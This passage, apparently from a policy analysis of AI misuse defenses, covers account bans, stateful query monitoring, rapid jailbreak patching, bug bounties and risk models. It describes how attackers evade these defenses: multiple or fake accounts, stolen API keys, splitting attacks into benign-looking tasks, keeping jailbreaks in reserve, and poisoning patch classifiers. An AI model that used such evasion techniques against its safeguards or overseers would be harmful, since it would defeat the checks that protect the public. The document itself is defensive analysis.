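A ban also gives the attacker information, because it shows that the latest query was too similar to earlier ones. The service can hide this by delaying the ban, but the attacker then gets extra queries. In one version that Chen and colleagues worked out, the delay gives the attacker up to 10% more queries and reduces the number of accounts needed from 97 to 88. A day's delay on a chatbot that allows a query every second would weaken the defense much more.

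In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that attackers have plenty of accounts, since earlier studies had found this to be common in online abuse. Their system compares each image with recent images from all users, so an attacker's earlier queries still count after they open a new account. It also rejects suspicious queries instead of banning the sender. Most of the attacks they tested needed thousands of queries, and the system usually detected them after two to six. When the attacker carried on after being detected, none of the attacks succeeded, compared with success rates of 78–100% against the system by Chen and colleagues.

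*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) reports that attackers who adapted to this kind of monitoring could raise their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% against four such defenses, including the two described here. Both had held up in their creators' own adaptive tests, much like the image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020.

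Companies have to test their monitoring against adaptive attackers too. They can't just add the expected cost of bans to the result of a classifier test, because a skilled attacker will try to search for jailbreaks in ways that trigger fewer flags or make the accounts look unrelated. In a proper test, the company would give the red team ordinary accounts and a budget for new ones, and tell them how the monitoring works. This would be a worst-case test of the whole system, with the result expressed as the attacker's cost.

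A monitor that counts more pairs of queries as similar catches more attacks, but it also flags more innocent users. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks stateful defenses can detect at a given false-positive rate. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) deals with attackers who mix in harmless queries or use several accounts to hide part of the attack sequence from the monitor.

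It isn't clear how well these results carry over to chatbots. A chatbot provider has more evidence of an attack, because its classifiers flag harmful content as well as suspicious patterns. But harmless users also send similar requests to chatbots much more often. A business may send the same template thousands of times a day with a different customer's name in it, and a student may reword one question until the answer makes sense. Chen et al. and Li et al. tested only images, so their low false-positive rates are weak evidence about text.

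### What Anthropic's threat reports show

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies testing their clients' defenses. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

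In the cost model, this makes $f$ very small. A classifier that judged each request alone would have had little to flag, and bans based on counting flags would have come late or not at all. Anthropic says the attack's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its busiest, the campaign sent thousands of requests at several per second, which no person could do by hand. The case is therefore good evidence for monitoring patterns of activity, although the monitoring didn't work soon enough to prevent every break-in.

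Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. It didn't say when the campaign started, so the delay before detection is unknown. Any delay would have helped the attackers, because Claude worked fast. In one example from the report, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database.

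A provider that takes a day to ban an account could still interrupt a search for a jailbreak that lasts more than a week, but it would be too late to stop an attacker who already has a jailbreak and can steal the data in an afternoon. An estimate of how much bans raise the cost of finding a jailbreak therefore doesn't show how much they reduce the harm from people who already have one.

A few weeks before GTG-1002 was detected, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had described a large-scale extortion scheme that also used Claude Code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Anthropic banned the accounts in every case.

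Several of these operations ran for weeks or longer. One hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another campaign produced false claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 election. Since the report covers operations disrupted from December onwards, that campaign apparently ran for at least two months.

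Some detections also depended on outsiders. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian activity in Africa. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. Tips can reveal operations that classifiers miss, but they usually arrive after the attacker has done something visible outside the platform.

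These cases don't show how long a typical attacker lasts before being banned, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and can't report operations it never found. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most capable models, which have stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. The time from first forbidden request to ban, for every banned account, would be more useful. A provider could calculate that from its own records and publish it without helping attackers much.

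### Attackers without an account to lose

The cost model assumes that attackers pay for their own accounts. Someone who steals a customer's API key, the code that lets a program use the model, doesn't pay for the account or the queries. The hacktivist ran the whole campaign on keys that organizations had accidentally left exposed online. Switching between keys mixed the malicious requests with the owners' normal traffic, which made the attack harder to spot. The provider can cancel a stolen key, but banning the account would punish the victim.

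Fraudulent resellers use stolen keys to sell cheap access to people who couldn't steal a key themselves, and they replace each key when it stops working. The provider sees requests from many strangers under one customer's name, so it can no longer learn much about any one person by counting flags per account. Buyers also take a risk. One group advertised discounted access to Claude, but passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details.

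Honest businesses that build products on a model raise a similar problem, because one account may serve thousands of people. The end-user identifiers that OpenAI offers help only if the business assigns them honestly and makes it hard for a banned person to get another.

Even new accounts may cost less than the $10 in the example. Feng and colleagues consider fake accounts so cheap that a defense based only on bans is trivial to break. Anthropic describes a criminal group that used software to open accounts in bulk on exchanges and online marketplaces, getting past those sites' automated identity checks. People running influence operations reached Claude itself through foreign phone numbers and a rotating set of accounts. None of these sources gives a price, but at $1 an account the attack in the first example would cost about $3,600 instead of $33,000.

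Privacy rules create another gap, because some business customers arrange for a provider not to keep their prompts and answers. The provider can still block requests as they arrive and count the flags, but it can't compare last week's requests with today's. The research on images suggests a compromise. Li and colleagues store scrambled fingerprints from which nobody can recover the original image. A provider could use such fingerprints to notice repeated requests, but its investigators couldn't read the requests themselves, so they would struggle to tell an attack from an authorized security test.

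If a model's weights are public, attackers can run it on their own computers, where nobody can ban them. Chen and colleagues accept that their defense stops working once the attacker has the model. Open models also help people attack closed ones, because an attacker can do most of the search on an open model and send only the finished prompts to the provider. In Luo and Han's test, the prompts of this kind that worked on Claude Sonnet 4 did so within 15 queries, so an attacker who wants only one request answered would trigger at most 15 flags, far too few for a ban in the example.

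### Harmless users who lose their accounts

A wrongful ban does more damage than a wrongful refusal, because the user loses access to everything, including saved work. As with refusals, the people most at risk are those whose ordinary questions look dangerous. Astra's safeguards blocked 4.7% of SecureBio's benign questions. At that rate, a biologist who asks 50 such questions a day would collect about 70 flags a month. If flags never expired, the biologist would reach a limit of 100 and be banned in about six weeks.

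An attacker who keeps the share of flagged queries down to 5% has almost the same record as this biologist, so no limit on the number of flags can separate the two. Raising the limit or letting flags expire protects the biologist but also makes the attack easier. The provider has to look at what the requests have in common. A scientist's questions change as the work progresses, while a program searching for a jailbreak sends many variations on the same few questions. A scientist who joins a vetted access program gives the provider another reason to trust the account.

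Human reviewers can catch some mistakes that a rule would miss, but a real attacker can continue while a review is under way. Temporary suspensions are a reasonable compromise because they immediately stop the attacker's search for a jailbreak and are easy to reverse. Providers could show how well this works by publishing how many suspensions and bans they overturn on appeal.

Even a justified ban leaves the classifier unchanged, so anyone else who has the same jailbreak can keep using it until the provider fixes the weakness.

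## Patching a jailbreak after it is found

A company that can't prevent every jailbreak can still limit how long each one works, an approach researchers call rapid response. When the company discovers a jailbreak through its own monitoring or because someone reports it, staff confirm that the jailbreak produces harmful answers, then have a language model write many similar prompts. They retrain the safeguard classifier on these prompts and check that the new version doesn't refuse more harmless requests than the old one.

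Without that last check, small increases in refusals could add up. If each patch made Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse another 0.01% of traffic, fifteen patches would raise their refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.20%.

### The original experiment

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed patching jailbreaks after they are found, because attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defenses within hours of release. They built a benchmark from six published jailbreak strategies. They gave each defense a few successful examples of each strategy, then measured the success rate of new attacks of the same kind and of modified versions that the defense had never seen.

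They compared five ways of using the examples:

- retraining the classifier that screens prompts
- training a simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts
- writing text-matching rules
- showing the existing classifier the five most similar known jailbreaks
- adding protective wording to the user's prompt

Retraining the classifier on one example of each strategy worked best. It cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on the modified versions, averaged over three models. Text-matching rules also did well on familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect on the modified ones.

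When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier only on the jailbreaks they had observed, about 12% of attacks across both kinds still succeeded. Adding 1,000 attempts per strategy, generated by a language model, reduced that to about 1.3%.

Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but the researchers think this is partly because the harmless prompts used for retraining and for measuring refusals came from the same collection. The refusal rate could be higher on other traffic, as Tehabsim and colleagues found when they moved detectors from one collection of prompts to another.

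The benchmark is also static. It shows that a patch can cover close variants of a known attack, but not how long the patch would hold up against an adaptive attacker.

### Patching in a live product

The most detailed evidence from a real product comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen company that sells a classifier for screening chatbot traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has updated the classifier since April 2026. A typical update takes about 16 hours.

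| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and prepare at least 30 examples | 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples | 5 hours |
| A program checks the examples and keeps the most useful | 3 hours |
| The company retrains the classifier | 6 hours |

Some updates need another eight hours of training. Sangfor's staff spent 40 to 90 hours on each threat when they did the work by hand.

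The system decides whether a new version is good enough using the $F_1$ score, which falls when the classifier misses attacks and also when it blocks harmless requests:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of harmful requests the classifier catches, $FP$ the number of harmless ones it blocks, and $FN$ the number of harmful ones it misses. On a scale of 0 to 100, a new version must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system writes new examples and tries again, and a person takes over after a second failure.

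Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language that the models writing the examples handle poorly.

A patch can reduce over-refusal. Before one update, the classifier caught 97% of harmful requests framed as role-play but blocked 67% of harmless ones. The new training set included harmless role-play, so the classifier learned not to treat the style itself as a sign of harm. After the update, it blocked under 2% of harmless role-play requests and caught slightly more attacks than before.

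Several of the paper's authors work for Sangfor. The threats they describe in detail include gambling and misinformation, where a few missed requests do limited damage. A score of 95 would leave many openings for an attacker who can try hundreds of prompts. The 16 hours also exclude the time before staff confirm a threat and the review before release.

Patching also gives attackers a new target. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic uses rapid response in its stronger safeguards. They found that people who submit jailbreaks can corrupt the classifier that the company trains on those jailbreaks. Sangfor keeps a person at the start of its process partly to make this harder.

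### How much harm happens before the patch

A simple model shows what speed is worth:

$$H = U \times a \times D$$

The number of harmful answers people get before a jailbreak is patched is $H = UaD$, where $U$ is the number of people using the jailbreak, $a$ is the number of harmful answers each gets per day, and $D$ is the number of days until the patch. If 50 people each get 20 harmful answers a day and the company takes 30 days to patch the jailbreak, they get 30,000 in total. If the company takes two days, they get 2,000. The faster patch reduces the number of harmful answers fifteenfold without making the jailbreak any harder to find.

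Speed matters even more when a jailbreak is spreading. If $g$ new people start using it each day, the total is roughly

$$H = \frac{a\,g\,D^2}{2}$$

Suppose five more people start using a jailbreak each day, and each gets 20 harmful answers a day. They would get 45,000 harmful answers if the patch took 30 days and about 11,000 if it took 15, so halving the delay would prevent three-quarters of them.

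$D$ includes the time the company takes to notice the jailbreak and the time it takes to repair the classifier. Sangfor's faster process saves about three days at most. If a jailbreak circulates unnoticed for 80 days and the number of users stays constant, saving three days prevents less than 4% of the harmful answers.

The model fails when a single answer can do irreversible damage. It counts every harmful answer equally, which is reasonable for harms such as phishing emails, where 2,000 are much less harmful than 30,000. But suppose one answer in 1,000 gives somebody the last information they need for an attack that kills many people. With 30,000 answers, at least one such attack is almost certain. With 2,000, the chance is still about 86%, and a patch can't take back an answer that somebody has already saved.

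Peng and colleagues accept this limit. They expect rapid response to work best when the company has time to notice a jailbreak, either because the attacker needs a long series of exchanges or because people try it on minor requests before using it for dangerous ones.

Clymer and colleagues build this delay into their example safety case. Their hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours and promises to bring any excessive risk under control within a month, by restricting access to the model if necessary. They simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared and nobody could patch it. Risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because would-be attackers needed a long time to make use of the model's help. The three-month figure depends on example values, and they assumed that news of the jailbreak wouldn't attract more attackers. They say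 a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

### Whether the company finds out in time

Peng and colleagues assumed that a company can recognize harmful answers through offline monitoring. If the company reviews a share $s$ of all answers and recognizes a share $d$ of the harmful ones it reviews, the average number of harmful answers before it spots the first is

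$$\frac{1}{s\,d}$$

If a company reviews 1% of answers and recognizes half of the harmful ones it reviews, a jailbreak will have produced an average of 200 harmful answers by the time the company notices it, however many people share it. In the example with 50 users, that would take about five hours. But a single careful attacker who needs only five answers would have a 97.5% chance of going unnoticed. Monitoring therefore works well for finding popular jailbreaks but poorly for finding those that people keep to themselves.

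A system designed to find new threats can still miss some. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that updates itself when it receives prompts unlike those it was trained on. When Ming and colleagues tested it on six new threats, it did not flag two kinds of misinformation as unusual, so it never learned to block them. Sangfor relies on its staff to find new jailbreak techniques in customer complaints, security forums and recent research papers.

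A bug bounty pays outsiders to report jailbreaks that monitoring misses. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its bounty for biology jailbreaks an ongoing program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. That is about three months' salary for a UK AISI specialist. A specialist who expects the search to take one month would need about a one-in-three chance of winning to break even.

OpenAI pays more for some other discoveries. Its main bug bounty offers a top reward of $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Its public program for AI safety problems excludes jailbreaks, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). Researchers can be paid for a biology jailbreak only through the private program. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* admitted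 only people the company had vetted and put all their findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make these agreements a main complaint in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. A researcher who has signed one may not be allowed to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. In the exposure model, a report that nobody reads leaves $D$ unchanged.

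Google has argued that it doesn't need a program for reporting jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Results from Peng and colleagues and from Sangfor support them, at least for techniques that resemble known ones, but Google may still be right about the hardest cases.

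Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to accept reports all year, publish how they grade them, and let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, alert every affected company at once, and publish how long each took to fix its model. Both have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Published repair times would still be valuable, because outsiders otherwise have to trust a company's claim that it patches quickly.

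Parts of such a system already exist. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 to Anthropic without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and can also report it to other companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Companies also send reports to each other, and one from Amazon led to a patch for Fable 5. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to the organization that has coordinated software fixes since 1988. Transluce, an independent testing group, commits in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to treat universal jailbreaks like security flaws and warn developers before publishing.

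All of these arrangements depend on secrecy until the fix is ready, but reports can leak. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw in Java that leaked in November, a month after a flaw in PHP leaked in the same way. The Java developers released a fix the same afternoon. A company that patches jailbreaks needs to be able to work that fast when a report leaks.

Reporting channels don't help when the finder would rather sell the jailbreak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes a criminal who posted six ways around Claude's safeguards on a Russian-language forum on March 31 and was offering a hacking tool built on them by June 21. It isn't clear how many of the techniques still worked after those 82 days. The forum post also recommended other models for requests that Claude refused, so a patch from Anthropic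 might have sent some users to those models.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. This would give the developer examples to train on, but a reliable buyer would also encourage people to make more jailbreaks to sell.

### Attackers adapt to patches

Supporters of the worst-case standard can reply that a patch covers only known techniques, and that attackers will find new ones. Sangfor's results support this. Its original classifier scored 58 on requests disguised in mathematical notation. The score rose to 69 after five updates for other threats, and reached 97 only after the update aimed at that technique. UK AISI likewise kept finding new universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 after OpenAI blocked the earlier ones.

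The reply is a good reason to test patching as a repeated contest, in which testers break the defense, the company repairs it, and the testers try again. Two times matter in each round. If $B$ is the time attackers need to find a new jailbreak after a patch, and $R$ is the time the company needs to notice and fix it, the share of time during which a working jailbreak exists is

$$\frac{R}{B + R}$$

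Suppose the company needs 16 hours to patch a jailbreak. If an expert finds a new one every 7 hours, the model would be open to attack about 70% of the time. If the search took 30 days, that would fall to about 2%. Fast patching therefore adds a lot of protection when a defense takes weeks to break, but it can't make up for a defense that experts break within hours.

Most tests record only one of these times. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during its public challenge, so the challenge measured how long people took to break them. Ming and colleagues measured repairs but had no attackers working against each new version. *DARWIN* (2026) comes closer to recording both, because it keeps training a classifier on the output of an attack program that also improves. The classifier caught an average of 95% of unsafe prompts on nine benchmarks, but this score doesn't show how long the attack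 program needed to beat each version.

Clymer and colleagues describe a test that could measure both. In it, the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours, or sooner if the testers get three harmful requests answered. The testers can spend months looking for jailbreaks and have money to buy them. OpenAI already has a program in which it fixes the jailbreaks that internal and external testers find, and it cites the program as evidence that Astra is much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. A company with such a program could publish both times for every round. If $B$ grew from one round to the next, the patches would be blocking more than just the latest jailbreak.

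The contest should also let testers save jailbreaks for later. The formula assumes that attackers start searching again only after a patch, but an attacker who has found three jailbreaks can use one and keep two in reserve. When the company blocks the first, the attacker switches to the second the same day, so patching quickly achieves almost nothing until the reserve runs out.

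## Which harms a costly-to-break defense is enough for

A jailbreak that someone keeps in reserve matters little if they use it to write scam emails, but a great deal if they use it to build a biological weapon. Whether a breakable defense is good enough therefore depends on the harm as well as on the cost to break. The expected loss from misuse is roughly

$$L = N \times s \times p \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who want to misuse the model, and $s$ is the share of them with the resources to break the defense. The chance that the model's output leads to harm is $p$, and the size of that harm is $D$.

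Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. All of them can spend $58, which was enough for FAR.AI to develop a jailbreak of Grok 4.5. Only one can spend over $14,000, FAR.AI's estimated minimum for the two strongest models it tested. The table compares a fraud that always succeeds and costs the victim $10,000 with an attack that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The $58 and $14,000 figures come from FAR.AI's tests, and the other numbers are only examples.

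| Harm | Expected loss at $58 | Expected loss at $14,000 | At $14,000, if the buyer shares the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $10 million | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | $100 billion | $100 million | $100 billion |

The more expensive defense prevents 99.9% of the loss in both cases. The remaining $10,000 of fraud is a minor problem, but in the catastrophe case, the one remaining attacker still has a 1% chance of causing the full $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million.

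Errors in the estimate of how many people could afford the jailbreak also matter more for the larger harm. If ten people could afford it instead of one, fraud losses would rise to $100,000, which is still small, but the expected loss from the catastrophe would rise to $1 billion. An error of that size is quite possible, since a skilled person might spend much less than FAR.AI's minimum.

The model doesn't account for attackers weighing the cost of an attack against what they would gain. Spending $14,000 to commit one fraud worth $10,000 loses money, so the last fraudster would probably give up too, unless the same jailbreak could be used to defraud many victims. Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe isn't looking for a profit and may spend everything they have.

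### Three kinds of harm

In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026*, Anthropic sorts the misuse it disrupted into seven areas, including scams, influence operations, cyberattacks and biological misuse. A company can't judge its defenses against all of these by the same standard.

Scams and most phishing happen often and do limited damage each time. The total loss depends on how many people give up trying to break the defense, so the most useful measure is the average effort people with ordinary skills need to break it. One expert who gets through adds little to the total. A company that insisted on stopping that expert would have to refuse many harmless requests to prevent a small loss. If the expert publishes the jailbreak, however, the average effort drops sharply, and the company has to patch quickly to limit losses.

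Ransomware and the theft of customer records can cost a business millions, but most businesses recover. Criminals who want money look for the cheapest method and can buy a jailbreak they didn't find, so the cost of the cheapest known jailbreak is a better measure of deterrence than the average cost. Suppose 20 gangs each have a 10% chance of collecting a $500,000 ransom with the model's help. Each gang's expected gain is $50,000, so a $14,000 jailbreak would deter none of them, while a $60,000 one would deter them all. If somebody sells a working jailbreak for $1,000, all 20 can go ahead, no matter how much it would cost to find a new one.

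For rare and irreversible harms, such as an engineered pandemic, the worst case is the right measure because one success is enough to cause the harm and no patch can undo it. An average over attackers tells us almost nothing about the most capable one. The estimates used to calculate expected loss are also least reliable for these harms, because there is no record of past cases. The worst case should still be plausible, and should include the strongest group that might really try, working against the whole system with its bans and monitoring.

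Some harms don't fit neatly into one group. Cyberattacks range from the theft of one password to the failure of a power grid. Many small frauds can add up to severe harm, and Meta counts widespread economic damage from large-scale scams among the cyber risks in its safety framework. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Anthropic for leaving cyber out of the main threats in its August assessment. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice.

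### From red-team results to an estimate of risk

A company that judges its defense by the cost to break it must decide which attackers to consider. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) includes this decision in the first of its five steps, in which the developer states what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it is considering and what it assumes about them. The developer then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is sufficient. UK AISI recommends that outside organizations collect some of the evidence or check it.

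UK AISI designed the five steps to suit any threat, so they don't include a minimum cost for breaking a defense. A developer could follow them all and still plan only for a weak attacker, but it would have to state that choice. UK AISI also encourages developers to publish a redacted version of their reasoning so that others can object.

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues adds a way to turn the results of red-teaming into a level of risk. As UK AISI explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a developer needs to know what result corresponds to an acceptable risk before it can use a test to decide on a release. The safety case calculates the expected damage per year as

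$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the average damage from a successful one, and $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time $t$ on it. The function $f_T(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates $R$ for a world without the model and again for a world with the model and its safeguards. The difference is the risk the model adds, and the developer releases the model only if that risk is below a limit set in advance.

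Safeguards reduce the risk by slowing attackers down:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

$p_{\text{pre}}$ is the attacker's chance of success with an unprotected model, and $p_{\text{post}}$ is the chance with safeguards. $Q$ is the number of harmful requests an attacker can use per day, and $E(r)$ is the extra time needed to get $r$ of them past the safeguards. The attacker eventually reaches the same chance of success as with an unprotected model, but $E(r)$ later.

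Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the project takes 20 days with an unprotected model. If getting around the safeguards takes another 30 days, the project takes 50. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days and a fifth would persist for 50, the safeguards reduce the share who finish from 50% to 20%. Even 30 days of extra work stops only three in five of the attackers who would otherwise have finished. The result depends heavily on attackers' patience, which a red team can't measure.

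Clymer and colleagues include part of the worst-case standard in their test. They want red-teamers who are better at evading safeguards than the average novice and have at least as many resources. These red-teamers would earn a bonus for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the developer. They would be stronger than the attackers the developer expects, though not necessarily the strongest in the world.

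The safety case also depends on the claim that the model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one route. No red team can test this claim, so the developer relies on experts to confirm it. The calculation also assumes that nobody can cause large-scale harm with less than two weeks' effort, and that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious ones. They also warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms. The method does not yet handle threats that need only a few requests.

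Companies have published some of the evidence such a case would need. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes the evidence from OpenAI and especially Anthropic as reasonably convincing about misuse, but not as a full safety case. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about how well its safeguards worked.

### Whether capable attackers need the model

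Developers often focus on unskilled attackers because experts seem to need a model's help least. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the main threat as someone who finds a universal jailbreak on the internet and uses it to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. The company aimed to put "significant obstacles" in this person's way, and rejected a goal of 100% effectiveness because the burden of the restrictions would outweigh the benefit.

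Results from Anthropic's public challenge suggest the obstacles are substantial. The four people who got answers to all eight questions each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. After getting seven answers, they each needed at least three more hours of active work to get the eighth. A weapons project with dozens of questions could take much longer, although a real attacker might not need answers that satisfy a grader.

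Anthropic expected that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At that rate, someone who needs 30 days of help would have to spread the work over five to ten months. But an attacker who saves up questions and asks them all on a day when a jailbreak works would lose much less time. Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might get a detailed plan quickly and carry it out alone. It considers this less likely than a project that needs continuing advice, and says its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little help.

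The company also judged six other routes unlikely, including finding a private jailbreak, buying one, misusing a trusted customer's access and stealing the model's weights. An attacker relying on a private jailbreak, for example, would have to find it well before bounty hunters and hobbyists did. UK AISI's automated attack weakens this argument, because a hostile team with the same skills would have kept its jailbreak secret.

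A well-funded group could also keep a jailbreak secret by offering the finder more than Anthropic would. Anthropic was paying up to $26,000 for a jailbreak at the time, which it calculated as $520 an hour for a 50-hour search.

Companies make similar assumptions about cyberattacks. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares its members' policies as of January 2026 and finds that most focus on people with limited skills. Amazon's threshold for stronger safeguards refers to a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. Microsoft's highest level covers both low-skilled attackers and well-resourced experts. OpenAI defines its levels by what the model can do and doesn't specify the attacker's skill. None of the thresholds in the comparison states how much a jailbreak should cost.

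The Forum suggests that highly skilled groups may get less immediate value from AI, but notes that they could also do the most harm. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 is evidence that such groups find AI worth using. A state-sponsored team that presumably had skilled hackers still used Claude for much of the work. Claude may not have let the team do anything new, but it saved labor, and a team that spends less time on each target can attack more of them.

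Even a small improvement in an expert's chances can matter more than a large relative improvement in a novice's. Suppose that a model raises each of 1,000 novices' chances of carrying out a catastrophic attack from zero to 1%, and each of five expert teams' chances from 20% to 25%. The expected number of extra attacks is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10 \quad \text{from novices}, \qquad 5 \times 0.05 = 0.25 \quad \text{from expert teams}$$

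It makes sense to deal with novices first, but as a defense gets better at deterring them, a developer can rely less on the argument that experts need the model least. Suppose a defense that costs $14,000 to break deters all but one novice and none of the expert teams. The remaining novice adds 0.01 expected attacks and the teams still add 0.25, so the teams account for 96% of the remaining added risk.

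The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 sets a higher standard as the possible harm grows. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, a developer should show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, even well-resourced groups, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. The highest standard, for models that could automate the work of top research teams, covers attackers backed by the most powerful states.

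These higher standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet all of them on its own. For novel weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse and to advise governments on the most worrying threats, but it doesn't commit to stopping a group with millions of dollars. If a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic could therefore follow its plan and still fall short of its recommendation.

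Anthropic believes its models haven't reached that point. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the company judged that Mythos 5, its most capable released model in June, couldn't replace human experts in developing such weapons, but found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use it to make one. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, but said it was somewhat uncertain about its judgment on novel weapons.

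### When another model gives the same help

A defense prevents less harm if attackers can get similar help elsewhere. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI describes the search for a weaker model as a race that ends when the attacker finds one, gives up or alerts security staff.

If a company makes a model impossible to jailbreak, the loss it prevents is roughly

$$N\,(p_A - p_B)\,D$$

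where $p_A$ is an attacker's chance of causing harm with the protected model and $p_B$ is the chance with the best alternative they can use. Take the 1,000 attackers and the $10 billion catastrophe again, with $p_A$ at 1%. If a weaker model that anyone can jailbreak gives them a 0.8% chance, a perfect defense on the stronger one prevents $20 billion of the $100 billion expected loss. If the weaker model gives them only a 0.1% chance, the same defense prevents $90 billion.

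Many models write well enough to produce a scam email, so a strong defense on one of them may prevent almost no harm. A defense can prevent much more when only the best models can help, as with finding unknown flaws in well-protected software. That benefit lasts until another model catches up. If that model has public weights, bans and patches can't stop its misuse.

Companies that compare themselves only with each other could use this reasoning to justify weak safeguards everywhere. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models that anyone can jailbreak. Neither company would prevent any harm by fixing only its own model, but fixing both could prevent all of it. Anthropic's ASL-3 report avoided this problem by measuring added harm against the tools available in 2023, so a competitor's weak safeguards didn't lower the standard. A fixed baseline gives every company a reason to protect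 its model, but it overstates how much one company's defense achieves on its own.

Anthropic now gives competitors' behavior more weight. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company justified its February 2026 policy mainly as a response to a collective action problem, because catastrophic risk depends on all the leading developers. Anthropic's August risk report covers both the total risk and the risk its own models add to what others already make possible, a choice Mowshowitz welcomes. Readers need both figures, since a small added risk can mean either that Anthropic's safeguards are strong or that everyone else's are weak.

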